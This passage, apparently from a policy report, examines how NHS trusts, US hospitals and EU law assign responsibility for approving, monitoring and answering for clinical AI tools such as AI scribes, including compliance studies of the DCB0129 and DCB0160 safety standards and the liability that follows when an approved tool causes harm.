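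Nobody monitors centrally whether trusts follow the two standards, so in early 2025 Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards (the bodies that plan and pay for local services). For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), they asked how many digital tools each organisation used and how many of those had the two safety cases. Of the 204 that replied, 178 gave a count, for a total of 14,747 tools. A product used at twenty trusts counts twenty times, because each trust needs its own DCB0160 safety case.

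Fewer organisations could answer the questions about safety cases, so the percentages cover only part of that total:

| Safety cases on record | Share of tools | Tools covered by the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only (DCB0129) | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| Organisation's only (DCB0160) | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

Roughly 22% of tools had a safety case from the organisation using them (the first and third rows combined). The other 78% or so had no local safety case on record to inform executives of the risk they were accepting. These figures don't show whether executives accepted the risk, because the researchers asked about documents and not about executive authorisation, and a trust could have a complete safety case that no executive ever saw.

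The median organisation had both safety cases for 25.6% of its tools, compared with 17.3% of all tools across organisations. The median is higher because it counts every organisation equally, and those with more tools tended to do worse. Thirteen organisations had both safety cases for every tool they used, and the largest of these had 50 tools. Sixteen organisations had no tools with both.

Organisations differ in what they count as a tool. One trust reported 1,115 and others reported three. One organisation replied that only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records) came under the standards. A trust that lists only its main record system looks better because it has few documents to find. Oskrochi and colleagues therefore think the true gap is larger than their figures suggest.

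But the count probably also includes some fairly harmless software. The standards define health IT as any product that provides electronic information for health or social care purposes, and the researchers took this to include clerical and purchasing systems. Later guidance narrowed the scope to products that affect direct care in near real time, so a trust that followed it had some excuse for leaving out other products.

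The study covers all digital tools and has no separate figure for AI. It measures missing documents rather than harm, and a tool without a safety case may work perfectly well. The researchers did not judge the quality of existing safety cases. They know of some that were lightly edited templates, and of others that a hospital had borrowed from elsewhere without adapting them to its own wards.

A council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that old systems which have run for years without trouble are probably less risky. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that some faults take years to come to light. QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's chance of heart disease, gave wrong answers in one company's software for GPs from 2009 to 2016, affecting up to 270,000 people. The example shows that years without known trouble are weak evidence of safety, though it doesn't show that a safety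 case would have found the fault. Most AI tools are too new for the council's argument to apply to them. It is less clear whether it applies to an old record system to which the vendor has since added AI.

### About one officer for each organisation

In August 2026 the researchers published a follow-up, *Unfit for the future?*, in the journal *BMJ Innovations*. They went back to the written comments that organisations had sent with their figures, and added unpublished data on how much time clinical safety officers had for the job. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, reports that 163 organisations gave figures for officers' hours. (The follow-up counts 211 replies and 14,848 tools, slightly more than the first paper, perhaps because of late answers.)

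The average organisation had the equivalent of 1.1 full-time clinical safety officers and the median had 1.0, according to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation*. Trusts averaged 1.3 and integrated care boards 0.4. These figures probably overstate the time available, because most officers do the work alongside another job.

In the first study, the average trust had 107 tools. Dividing them among 1.3 officers gives each full-time officer about 82, or less than three days per tool in a year of 220 working days. In that time the officer would have to identify hazards with the clinical staff, read the manufacturer's safety case, approve the hazard log and repeat some of this whenever the vendor issued an update. Some tools need less attention than others, and many change little from year to year, but an AI scribe that a vendor updates every month could easily take the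 time available for several tools.

Eleven organisations said that the officer's work was part of a senior leader's role, such as chief nurse or associate medical director. The researchers worry that these leaders have the least time for it. A chief nurse who approves the safety case and is also one of the executives who accept the risk is partly checking her own work. But she can oppose a project far more effectively than a junior pharmacist who does safety work one day a week.

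That matters because officers often have to challenge senior people at an awkward moment, such as just before the trust signs a contract. In the first paper, Oskrochi and colleagues wrote that officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online and self-paced. They also say that confidence is one of the qualities of a good officer, and that inexperienced officers find it harder to stay independent.

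The follow-up blames four things for the missing safety cases, and each makes the others worse:

- **Poor understanding of the standards:** staff don't know which tools the standards cover or what they require.
- **Weak oversight:** some organisations have no central list of their systems, so they can't tell what is missing.
- **Ineffective checking:** the safety work often starts only after an incident or at the next upgrade, when it should come before the purchase.
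- **A part-time role:** organisations treat the officer's job as an extra duty for someone who already has a post.

In the first study, one organisation said it didn't ask for DCB0129 documents when buying software because suppliers "should provide this by default", and that it kept no record of them. Another had started its clinical safety process only in 2022 and applied it just to new systems and upgrades. In the follow-up, some organisations refused to answer because they said doing so might hinder the prevention or detection of crime.

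Clinicians, as well as the people who run IT, can be unaware of the rules. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) reports that when NHS England wrote to clinicians in 2025 about their responsibilities in using AI scribes, it became clear that many did not know they had any legal obligations. Grimes and Oskrochi also worked on the compliance studies and mention their own commercial work in the field, so they have some interest in hospitals doing more compliance work, although the studies' figures came from the organisations themselves.

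The four causes are only plausible explanations, because the comments are short and nobody could ask the people who wrote them what they meant. The researchers' warning of patient harm on an "unprecedented scale" goes well beyond their data, since neither study counted any harm. The evidence that officers are short of time is stronger, and it suggests that a trust planning to buy ten AI tools should work out who will do the safety work before it buys the first.

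### Why "must comply" does not yet apply

The legal basis for both standards is section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The section originally required NHS bodies to "have regard to" a standard, which in English law generally means taking it seriously into account and having a good reason for departing from it. An amendment that took effect on 7 July 2025 replaced this with a duty to comply.

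The change does not yet apply to DCB0129 or DCB0160. According to the background paper for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, organisations must still "have regard to" the present versions, and future revisions are likely to use the stronger power. The paper doesn't give the legal reason. It is probably that the stronger duty came in with new regulations on how to make a standard, and the present versions, published in 2018, long predate those regulations.

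This is easy to get wrong, and NHS England's own pages don't help. On NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*, a web page about the same review, readers learn that the Act requires compliance. Oskrochi and colleagues also call the standards a legal requirement. If the background paper is right, a missing safety case does not by itself prove that a trust has broken the law. A trust that had written down why it was leaving its oldest systems until their next upgrade might have a fair defence. One that bought an AI scribe last year and never opened the standard would struggle to argue that it had any regard for it. (Compensation is a separate matter, and the indemnity schemes run by NHS Resolution cover NHS care that involves AI.)

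Under a second change, in force since 5 February 2026, IT suppliers can also be required to comply. Until a new version of DCB0129 imposes that requirement, a trust's best option when a supplier won't produce a safety case is to refuse to buy the product.

A stronger duty will probably achieve little if nobody checks compliance. The follow-up study recommends that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, enforce the standards, and that NHS England add compliance to the national framework it uses to judge trusts' performance. Inspectors could fairly easily ask for a list of a trust's AI tools and the name of the person who accepted the risk of each. They would find it harder to tell a thoughtful safety case from a generic template with the trust's name added.

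### What the 2026 review asked

NHS England held 11 focus groups in the first half of 2025 and ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. All the focus groups wanted to keep mandatory standards, but they thought that current compliance checks were too weak and that the standards had gaps, including AI governance.

NHS England asked 41 questions in the questionnaire for its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Several were about clinical safety officers, including whether the standards should still require one, whether the role needed a clearer definition, and whether there should be a defined supporting role. NHS England also asked whether experienced people who are not registered health or care professionals should be able to become officers. Allowing safety engineers to do so would ease the shortage, and some of them would know far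 more about how software fails than clinicians do. But they might not understand how a missed alert affects patients on a ward at night, so the hospital would need to pair them with someone who did.

The focus groups liked the idea of setting fewer requirements for lower-risk products, which would let officers spend their few days on higher-risk tools. But it would also give suppliers and project teams a reason to argue that their product belongs in the lower tier, just as the engineers with the truck ramp had a reason to prefer "remote" to "occasional". An AI scribe would be hard to classify, since it looks like office software but can put a wrong dose into a patient's record.

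The questionnaire covered AI rather cautiously. Its question on whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology was in the third section, where answers were optional. NHS England had told respondents that any changes to the standards themselves would probably come from answers to the second section. The question on organisational accountability was also in the third section, and was mainly about risks that can pass from one system to another. None of the 41 questions asked directly who in top management should accept residual risk, or whether that person may delegate the decision. Respondents could raise this only in the open questions, such as one that invited them to propose new wording for any requirement.

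The questionnaire also described the officer's job loosely, as providing "clinical sign-off that the technology can be used safely in practice". An executive could easily take this to mean that the officer has made the decision.

*My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* (Flashman, 2026) summarises the response of Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning. He argues that the standards are the right instrument but have in practice turned into paperwork for procurement. He wants clinical safety officers to have time, authority and protection, data on digital incidents to feed into the NHS's national reporting system, and patients to be included in the framework. He describes the organisation as accepting residual risk "on behalf of its patients", whereas under requirement 2.2.2 top management accepts it on behalf of the organisation.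 If the risk is accepted on patients' behalf, it is harder to explain why they have no part in the decision.

NHS England promised a report on the responses, with its proposed approach to revising the standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. By early December 2026 it had not published the report, and the 2018 versions still applied. In October, the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a separate inquiry, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). That inquiry's report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), has a chapter on responsibility across the health system, but accepting its recommendations does not determine what happens to either standard.

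## United States: how hospital committees approve AI tools

The United States has no national equivalent of DCB0160, the English standard that requires top management to accept a health IT system's residual risk. The legal scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen write in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is unclear who should set the rules for clinical AI, test it and pay when it goes wrong. American hospitals therefore write their own procedures, and those that describe them publicly mostly rely on a committee.

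### From a request to the committee

Deepti Pandita, the chief medical information officer (a doctor who oversees clinical software) at UCI Health, leads the AI committee at the southern California university hospital system. According to *Who gets to say, 'yes,' to AI at UCI Health?* in Becker's Hospital Review, proposals can come from campus researchers or ward clinicians, and Pandita first asks what problem the tool would solve.

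The vendor then fills in a long questionnaire about data privacy, how the algorithm works and whether it might be biased (less accurate for some groups of patients). IT staff, data scientists and AI researchers check the answers. Only proposals that pass go to the committee, so the technical reviewers can stop a tool before the committee's senior clinicians discuss it. That seems right when a vendor won't explain where patients' data goes, but less obviously so when a tool has a known weakness that clinicians might consider acceptable.

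A vendor could also answer every question on a questionnaire truthfully without having evidence that its product helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. He could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

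Hospitals can't review every proposed AI tool equally closely, so some sort them first. At Bryan Health in Nebraska, a workgroup decides whether a tool needs a full review, according to Joyce and colleagues. If it does, five smaller groups examine it: clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Each group has its own 12 questions. Parkview Health in Indiana sorts tools into high, medium and low risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?* Tools that influence diagnosis or treatment get several rounds of testing, while a scheduling assistant gets a lighter review. Putting a tool in the lowest tier comes close to approving it, so whoever does the sorting has more power than it might appear.

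At UCI, the committee includes the chief medical officer, the chief nursing executive, compliance officers, lawyers and operational leaders. Pandita wants everyone who will use, install, maintain or govern a tool to have a seat. The committee can refuse a proposal, but the published account doesn't specify whether one member can block it or a majority decides. It also doesn't describe a separate step in which someone accepts the residual risk.

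### Local testing and the pilot

Before using a tool routinely, a hospital can run it on its own patients' records and compare the output with its clinicians' decisions and the patients' outcomes. Palmieri and colleagues cite a January 2025 paper which found that 61% of American hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had tested it for bias. More hospitals may run these tests now, and the percentages don't show how thorough the tests were. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) found that about a quarter of hospitals were using FDA-cleared AI for medical imaging in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring.

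WakeMed, a hospital system in North Carolina, first tests AI tools in small pilots with what its chief medical information officer calls "engaged clinicians". These doctors can in practice reject a tool by going back to typing their notes, and the hospital can decline to expand the pilot. But a small pilot with enthusiastic doctors may miss the most important failures.

Suppose ten doctors try the imaginary hospital's AI scribe for two weeks and produce 2,000 notes. At the earlier rate of one wrong dose in 500 drafts, about four drafts will contain one. If the doctors catch nine in ten, an average of 0.4 wrong doses will reach a patient's record. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that none will, in which case the committee would hear that the pilot went perfectly. The keen doctors in the pilot may also read their drafts more carefully than their colleagues will. To learn the true error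 rate, somebody would have to compare the original drafts with the recordings, including the drafts that the doctors corrected.

Published studies of AI scribes mostly haven't measured the accuracy of the notes systematically. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a trial covering 20 clinicians and 8,527 consultations that measured documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A larger randomised trial, with 238 doctors and two competing scribes, also focused on efficiency. Its researchers noticed occasional inaccuracies but had no systematic way to describe or resolve them. A committee that relies on such studies will learn much more about a scribe's benefits than its risks.

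### Who owns the tool after go-live

A March 2026 white paper by Joyce and colleagues, published by the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, proposes two separate teams for each tool. The deployment team prepares the tool for use and includes a business owner, who knows the clinical work the tool will affect, and a technology owner, who knows the tool. A tool from an outside vendor still needs a technology owner inside the hospital, and some hospitals appoint someone from their IT staff.

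The deployment team tests the tool and writes the plans for managing its risks and monitoring it. A governance team then reviews this work, asks for changes and reports its recommendations to the hospital's main AI governance body. If possible, no one should serve on both teams, so that the people who want the tool don't review their own case for it. At UCI, by contrast, the people who will use and install a tool sit on the committee that judges it. They know the work best, but they may also have spent months preparing the proposal.

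The white paper also recommends that the hospital name the people who will put precautions in place, read the monitoring results and manage updates. Someone must be accountable for final safety decisions, but the paper leaves open whether that person belongs to the deployment team, the governance team or the senior governance body. This is the most important choice, because if the business owner makes those decisions, an enthusiast for the tool can overrule the people who were supposed to check it, and separating the teams achieves little.

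Duke Health, the hospital system linked to the institute, gives every AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner. For the imaginary hospital's scribe, these might be the doctor who runs the clinics and someone in IT. When staff report a safety event that may involve AI, a clinical reviewer from the governance programme joins the owners. Economou, one of the white paper's authors, works in that programme, so the example partly describes her own work. The paper doesn't test whether hospitals with separate teams have fewer failures.

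Ngwu also wants a named clinical owner alongside a committee. Before launch, the committee should approve the measures that staff will monitor and how often they will review them. It should also agree on what would count as a serious problem, such as more false alarms, important missed cases or much worse results for one group of patients. Agreeing early makes it easier to say no once clinics depend on the tool.

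### Updates, reviews and retirement

A committee's approval covers the version it examined. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) recommends that hospitals require documented approval for each update, choose the tests beforehand, and keep a way to return to the old version. Under Joyce and colleagues' scheme, a tool may need another review if it or its risk plan changes.

It is less clear who can refuse an update. If the vendor runs the software on its own servers, it may replace the old version for every customer at once. The technology owner can object, but the hospital may have to either accept the new version or stop using the tool. A hospital that wants another option probably has to negotiate it before signing the contract, for example by requiring a month's notice and access to the old version during that month.

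AI inside the electronic record system is even harder to control, because the hospital can't easily drop the record system. UCI runs its own "second pass" on algorithms that come with its records software. A study summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* found that the vendors of these systems significantly influence how university hospitals govern AI. A committee may therefore find it harder to refuse an AI scribe from its records vendor than one from a small company.

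Scheduled reviews need figures for each clinic as well as an average. Suppose ten equally busy clinics use the scribe, and an update triples the rate of wrong doses at one clinic where many patients speak with an accent the updated scribe handles badly. The rate at that clinic rises from 1 in 500 drafts to 1 in 167. The average across all ten rises only to about 1 in 417, which a committee looking at a quarterly chart could easily attribute to chance.

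A hospital should retire a tool when it crosses a safety limit and the problem can't be fixed, or when nobody needs the tool any more. Joyce and colleagues want the deployment team to write a shutdown plan before launch, and the hospital to reassign responsibility when people change jobs. Otherwise both of a tool's owners can leave while it is still in use, and nobody will be responsible for proposing its retirement.

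### What the Joint Commission asks for

The nearest thing to a national standard is the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance that the two organisations issued in September 2025. The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of American hospitals. The Coalition for Health AI, or CHAI, is a group led by clinicians that also includes industry. Their guidance has seven parts, which Palmieri and colleagues summarise:

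| Part of the guidance | What it asks a hospital to do |
|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Set up a group of leaders, clinicians and specialists to choose and oversee tools, and report AI activity and harm to the board |
| Privacy and transparency | Control the use of patients' data, tell patients when AI affects their care, and seek consent where relevant |
| Data security | Encrypt data, restrict and record access to it, and plan for security incidents |
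| Quality monitoring | Get test results from the vendor and keep testing after launch, more often for tools closer to patient care |
| Safety reporting | Include AI in the hospital's reporting system and send anonymised reports to independent bodies |
| Risk and bias | Look for risks and bias before and after launch, and test on local data |
| Training | Train staff for their own roles and give them guidance on each tool |

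The guidance applies to AI scribes and scheduling tools as well as those that advise on treatment, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. It is not binding, and in January 2026 Palmieri and colleagues noted that the Joint Commission had not made it part of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. In their summary, none of the seven parts requires a particular person to accept the residual risk. The board must be told about AI, but it does not have to decide whether to accept the risk.

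In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the guidance. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and education. Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) explains that the programme doesn't evaluate individual products or how hospitals use them. A certified hospital may therefore still have made a poor decision about its scribe.

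Ken Grubbs and William Walders, two Joint Commission executives, told Healthcare Dive that a hospital needs a suitable governance structure and a register of its AI products, and must track changes to them. The Joint Commission considered prescribing who should sit on the committee, but decided against it because in a very small hospital the chief operating officer may also do building maintenance. Hospitals also decide which tools need review. Someone had asked Walders whether the committee should review AI in the laundry's washing machines. He thought not, but left the decision to the hospital.

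Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest hospital network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification. According to Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*, its chief of medical informatics said the network had been refining its AI governance for years. The network was apparently well organised before it was certified, so its certificate is weak evidence that certification improves hospitals.

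Other accreditors have followed. In August, Pennic (2026) reported in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* that URAC had given its first healthcare AI accreditations to three companies, Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. In December, the American College of Radiology launched a programme that will examine how radiology facilities govern, introduce and monitor AI. It will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

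### Oversight after launch

Hospitals' plans for monitoring AI tools are generally less developed than their plans for approving them. When Joyce and colleagues described Bryan Health's 60 questions, the health system was still working out its criteria for overseeing tools already in use.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. This claim is stronger than the finding supports, because researchers writing about a tool's accuracy may not mention a committee that reviews it every quarter. Yesil also doesn't say who wrote the review or which journal published it,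 so it is hard to check how the reviewers chose the studies.

Published guidance has a similar gap. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 publications on developing and evaluating software that supports clinical decisions. Twenty-three made some recommendation about involving health professionals, but none suggested involving them in monitoring the software after launch. A hospital that followed one of these frameworks could consult its nurses throughout the project but have no arrangement for hearing from them after it ended.

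*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that hospitals rarely have the money or an obligation to do it. The COVID-19 pandemic showed why re-evaluation matters. Models built before the pandemic performed unpredictably once hospitals' patients and work had changed.

Monitoring is also technically difficult. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, calls for research into which measurements should trigger action and how to check accuracy when the right answer arrives late or not at all. If an alert warns a nurse that a patient is getting worse, and she acts in time and the patient recovers, the records may make a correct alert look like a false alarm. A committee might then switch off a working alert because it appeared to raise too many false alarms.

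There is at least one working example of fuller monitoring. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* describes a continuous system that combines controlled experiments, output scoring, clinician feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking. The team was describing its own system, and knew of no earlier published example. The paper shows that a hospital can monitor an AI tool this way, but not that doing so reduces harm to patients.

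### Does the committee accept the risk?

The authority of AI committees varies by hospital. At UCI, a proposal needs the committee's approval. At Valley Health System in New Jersey, an AI task force assesses the risk and makes recommendations, but clinicians decide which products would serve their patients best. Nadeem Ahmed, Valley's chief medical information officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that this builds expertise in assessing AI while respecting clinicians' independent authority. Bryan's workgroup gives the installation team a risk profile. The study of university hospitals found that at some, one person decides whether to use a model, with no consistent requirements for evaluating it.

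Valley's arrangement makes most sense when a doctor can judge each output, as with a scribe's draft. It works less well for a deterioration alert that covers every bed. Choosing such a product means accepting a risk for patients whom the clinicians who chose it may never meet, so the independence a doctor has in treating her own patients doesn't really give her the authority to do it. (How far hospitals can delegate such choices to departments is a larger question.)

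When the committee does decide, a group vote can make it unclear who is responsible, as it can in an English trust's information governance group. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for clinical AI whose oversight nobody has clearly assigned or put into practice. A committee can create one by accident if its lawyer votes on the contract, its data scientist votes on the test results and nobody weighs the harm to patients.

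Defenders of committees reasonably reply that no single person knows enough. A chief medical officer may not notice, for example, that a test left out the hospital's Spanish-speaking patients. Palmieri and colleagues add that AI oversight can fit into hospitals' existing quality and safety structures. Drug committees have also made decisions for decades without obvious trouble.

Drugs differ, though, because a doctor still chooses each prescription. When an alert fails to fire for a patient, no clinician has made that decision, so the committee's vote may have been the last time anyone considered the risk. This is a strong reason to follow Ngwu and have both a committee and a named owner. The committee would supply the knowledge, and an executive would formally accept the residual risk of tools that act without a clinician checking each output.

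### What reviews cost and how small hospitals manage

None of these hospitals reports how much staff time a review takes, so this rough estimate uses invented numbers. Suppose two people from each of Bryan's five groups spend three hours each on a tool, an analyst spends a 40-hour week testing it, and twelve committee members spend an hour each reading and discussing the results. The review takes 82 hours in total. If monitoring then takes four hours a month, it will have taken more time than the review before the end of the second year. Monitoring ten tools would take 480 hours a year, more than a quarter of one person's working time.

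A large university hospital can manage this, but Palmieri and colleagues point out that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many are in rural areas with little money. They expect such hospitals to buy standard products and trust the vendor's assurances, because they may be unable to check for bias independently. They think the Joint Commission's guidance will be a goal for many of these hospitals rather than a standard they can meet.

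The Joint Commission has tried to make its certification flexible. Grubbs told Healthcare Dive that the organization had asked hospitals how much work the certification would involve and changed it in response. Walders thinks a clinic buying an ultrasound machine with AI shouldn't need seven specialists to approve it. This flexibility makes certification possible for small hospitals but doesn't give them the expertise they lack. A committee of two people who know little about AI can hold proper meetings and still miss a fault in a product.

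Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each review the same AI tools. Hospitals rely on state licensing agencies rather than examining every doctor's competence from scratch, but AI has no such agency. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories that would test algorithms for everyone. The Biden administration was sympathetic to the proposal, but the Trump administration opposed it. Critics worry that a private coalition with many industry members could favour the largest vendors and become a de facto regulator.

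A central laboratory could measure how often an AI scribe's drafts contain an invented dose, but even a good one couldn't determine whether a hospital's own doctors read those drafts. The hospital would only have to check what happens to the errors in its clinics. That is a much smaller job, which two or three sensible people could do by planting errors in practice drafts and counting how many the doctors catch.

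Hospitals can share some of the monitoring too. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating organisations, as Joyce and colleagues describe. Each organisation receives reports, and the pooled data can reveal trends sooner than a single hospital could find them. There is no obvious equivalent for AI scribes, so a small hospital might do best to wait until a larger neighbour has used one for a year and then ask about any problems.

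## Who answers when an approved tool causes harm

An executive accepts the risk of an AI scribe. Six months later, a doctor says 5 mg and the scribe writes 50 mg in the draft note. The doctor signs it at the end of a crowded clinic, a colleague prescribes from it, and the patient spends four days in intensive care. The safety documents that the executive read had listed a few errors like this as expected, but only the doctor signed the note.

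### Who pays for the overdose

Courts have decided very few cases about clinical AI, so lawyers mostly have to predict how ordinary negligence law would apply. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) do this for American surgeons in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, and most of their reasoning also applies to AI scribes.

They think a hospital could be negligent if it bought an unverified tool, neglected updates, or kept using a tool after it began to perform badly. A lawyer for the overdosed patient would therefore ask whether the hospital tested the scribe and tracked its errors. If the hospital loses, it or its insurer pays. The executive who accepted the risk will rarely pay personally, though he might lose his job.

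The doctor is negligent if a reasonably competent colleague would have caught the error. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool and have held them liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software. A malpractice settlement made on the doctor's behalf goes into the National Practitioner Data Bank even if an insurer pays, but one made only on the hospital's behalf does not. American hospitals must check this federal register before they let a doctor practise.

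Rejecting a tool's advice may not protect a doctor either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public, the kind of people who serve on American juries, judged imaginary cases. When the AI recommended something unusual and the doctor gave standard care instead, she was no safer from blame if the patient came to harm.

A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty design, poor testing or a failure to warn. But a vendor that warns hospitals about wrong doses and tells doctors to check every draft strengthens its defence and makes a doctor who misses a wrong dose look more at fault. Vendors also write contracts that disclaim liability or make the hospital cover their losses. In the European Union, they will soon be less able to do this. A new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An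 injured patient must show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but need not show that the maker was careless.

The patient bears the injury whatever a court decides. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a patient harmed by an unavoidable risk that the surgeon properly explained doesn't automatically have a claim. The better the hospital, the vendor and the doctor do their jobs, the harder it is to prove that any of them was negligent, so an executive can properly accept a risk that the patient ends up bearing alone.

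### The hospital adopts the scribe and the clinician signs the note

Official guidance divides responsibility for scribes in a similar way. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, compared 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments and health systems. Only 13 are about scribes, and the other 61 cover related subjects such as medical devices, privacy and doctors' professional duties. Atiku searched Google, official websites and references in other documents until 10 May 2026, and coded passages from the 74 documents under 17 headings, including consent, verification and training.

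Under the guidance on AI scribes, the organisation is responsible for adopting the tool. NHS England, for example, expects the organisation to arrange the safety case, the privacy assessment and the monitoring. The clinician remains responsible for the finished note. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health tells clinicians to confirm that each note is "true, accurate, and complete", and the Medical Council of New Zealand reminds doctors that they cannot transfer their registration to an AI system.

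Atiku calls the idea that connects these two positions a "drafting fiction": everyone treats the scribe's output as a draft until a clinician reviews and signs it. "Fiction" here means a useful convention, as in "legal fiction", not a lie. This is reasonable if the review is real, but the documents rarely explain what a review involves. They don't settle whether the doctor should compare the draft with her memory, a transcript or the recording, and few of those about scribes mention how long the review should take or how a clinic should protect time for it.

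Errors made by AI scribes can be hard to spot. Hywel Dda, a Welsh health board, warned that a scribe might turn "does" into "does not". An NHS centre in south-west England found errors in the summaries from every product it tested, and the products' accuracy changed as suppliers updated them. A doctor who has learned which mistakes her scribe tends to make may have to relearn them after an update.

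Ontario's privacy commissioner expects doctors to be careful, but also wants the software to flag text that nobody has reviewed and prevent its disclosure until somebody verifies it. That gives the organisation and its vendor a role too, although the software can't detect whether the doctor who clicked "reviewed" actually read the note.

Atiku coded all the documents alone and, on a second reading, removed 344 of the 714 codes first assigned. The revision shows some care, but also how much depends on one person's judgement. The study left out guidance from doctors' organisations, such as the British Medical Association, because they have no regulatory authority. Those organisations seem most likely to take the clinician's side, so the sample may make official opinion look more settled than professional opinion is.

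The study also can't show what hospitals do or how a court would divide the blame. The south-west centre's summary of the English position puts liability for a non-compliant scribe on the deploying organisation "or" the individual user, which leaves open which of them is liable.

### Europe's duty to give overseers authority

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the conditions under which people oversee a tool. Article 26 requires "deployers", the organisations (including hospitals) that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

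A hospital could still decide which staff oversee a tool, but it could hardly comply by naming a ward nurse who isn't allowed to disregard the alert she oversees. The Article doesn't define "support", though a doctor with forty drafts to sign and no time to read them could fairly argue that she lacks it.

The hospital must also monitor the system and tell staff and their representatives before using it on them at work. If the hospital has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Article makes no exception to this duty for risks that an executive has already accepted.

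None of this applies yet. An amendment published in July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives two start dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

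An AI tool that helps triage patients in the emergency department will probably come under Article 26 before a deterioration alert on the wards does. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* also lists 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, a deadline that might apply to some public hospitals. The amendment also softened a more general duty, which required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI. The Commission and national governments are now to support them in developing that understanding.

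The high-risk duties may never apply to most medical devices. The July amendment exempted machinery from most of the high-risk rules but not medical devices, as Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes with regret. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would exempt medical devices too, but let the Commission add specific requirements later. The Parliament's health committee has backed a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, though RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* doesn't mention the AI clause. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December 2026.

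### American rules on decision support

American hospitals already have one firm duty. A federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, bars them from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable efforts to identify which tools use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) shows that the rule was still in force in July 2026. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the rule covers paper checklists as well as software, but not tools for scheduling, billing codes or staffing.

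Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* lists hospitals among the organisations that must take these steps. That is sensible, because a nurse can't see which data an alert uses. But the duty to search for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs. An AI scribe that garbles the speech of patients with strong accents doesn't use national origin as an input, so a hospital could search diligently, miss the scribe, and perhaps still break the general ban on discrimination.

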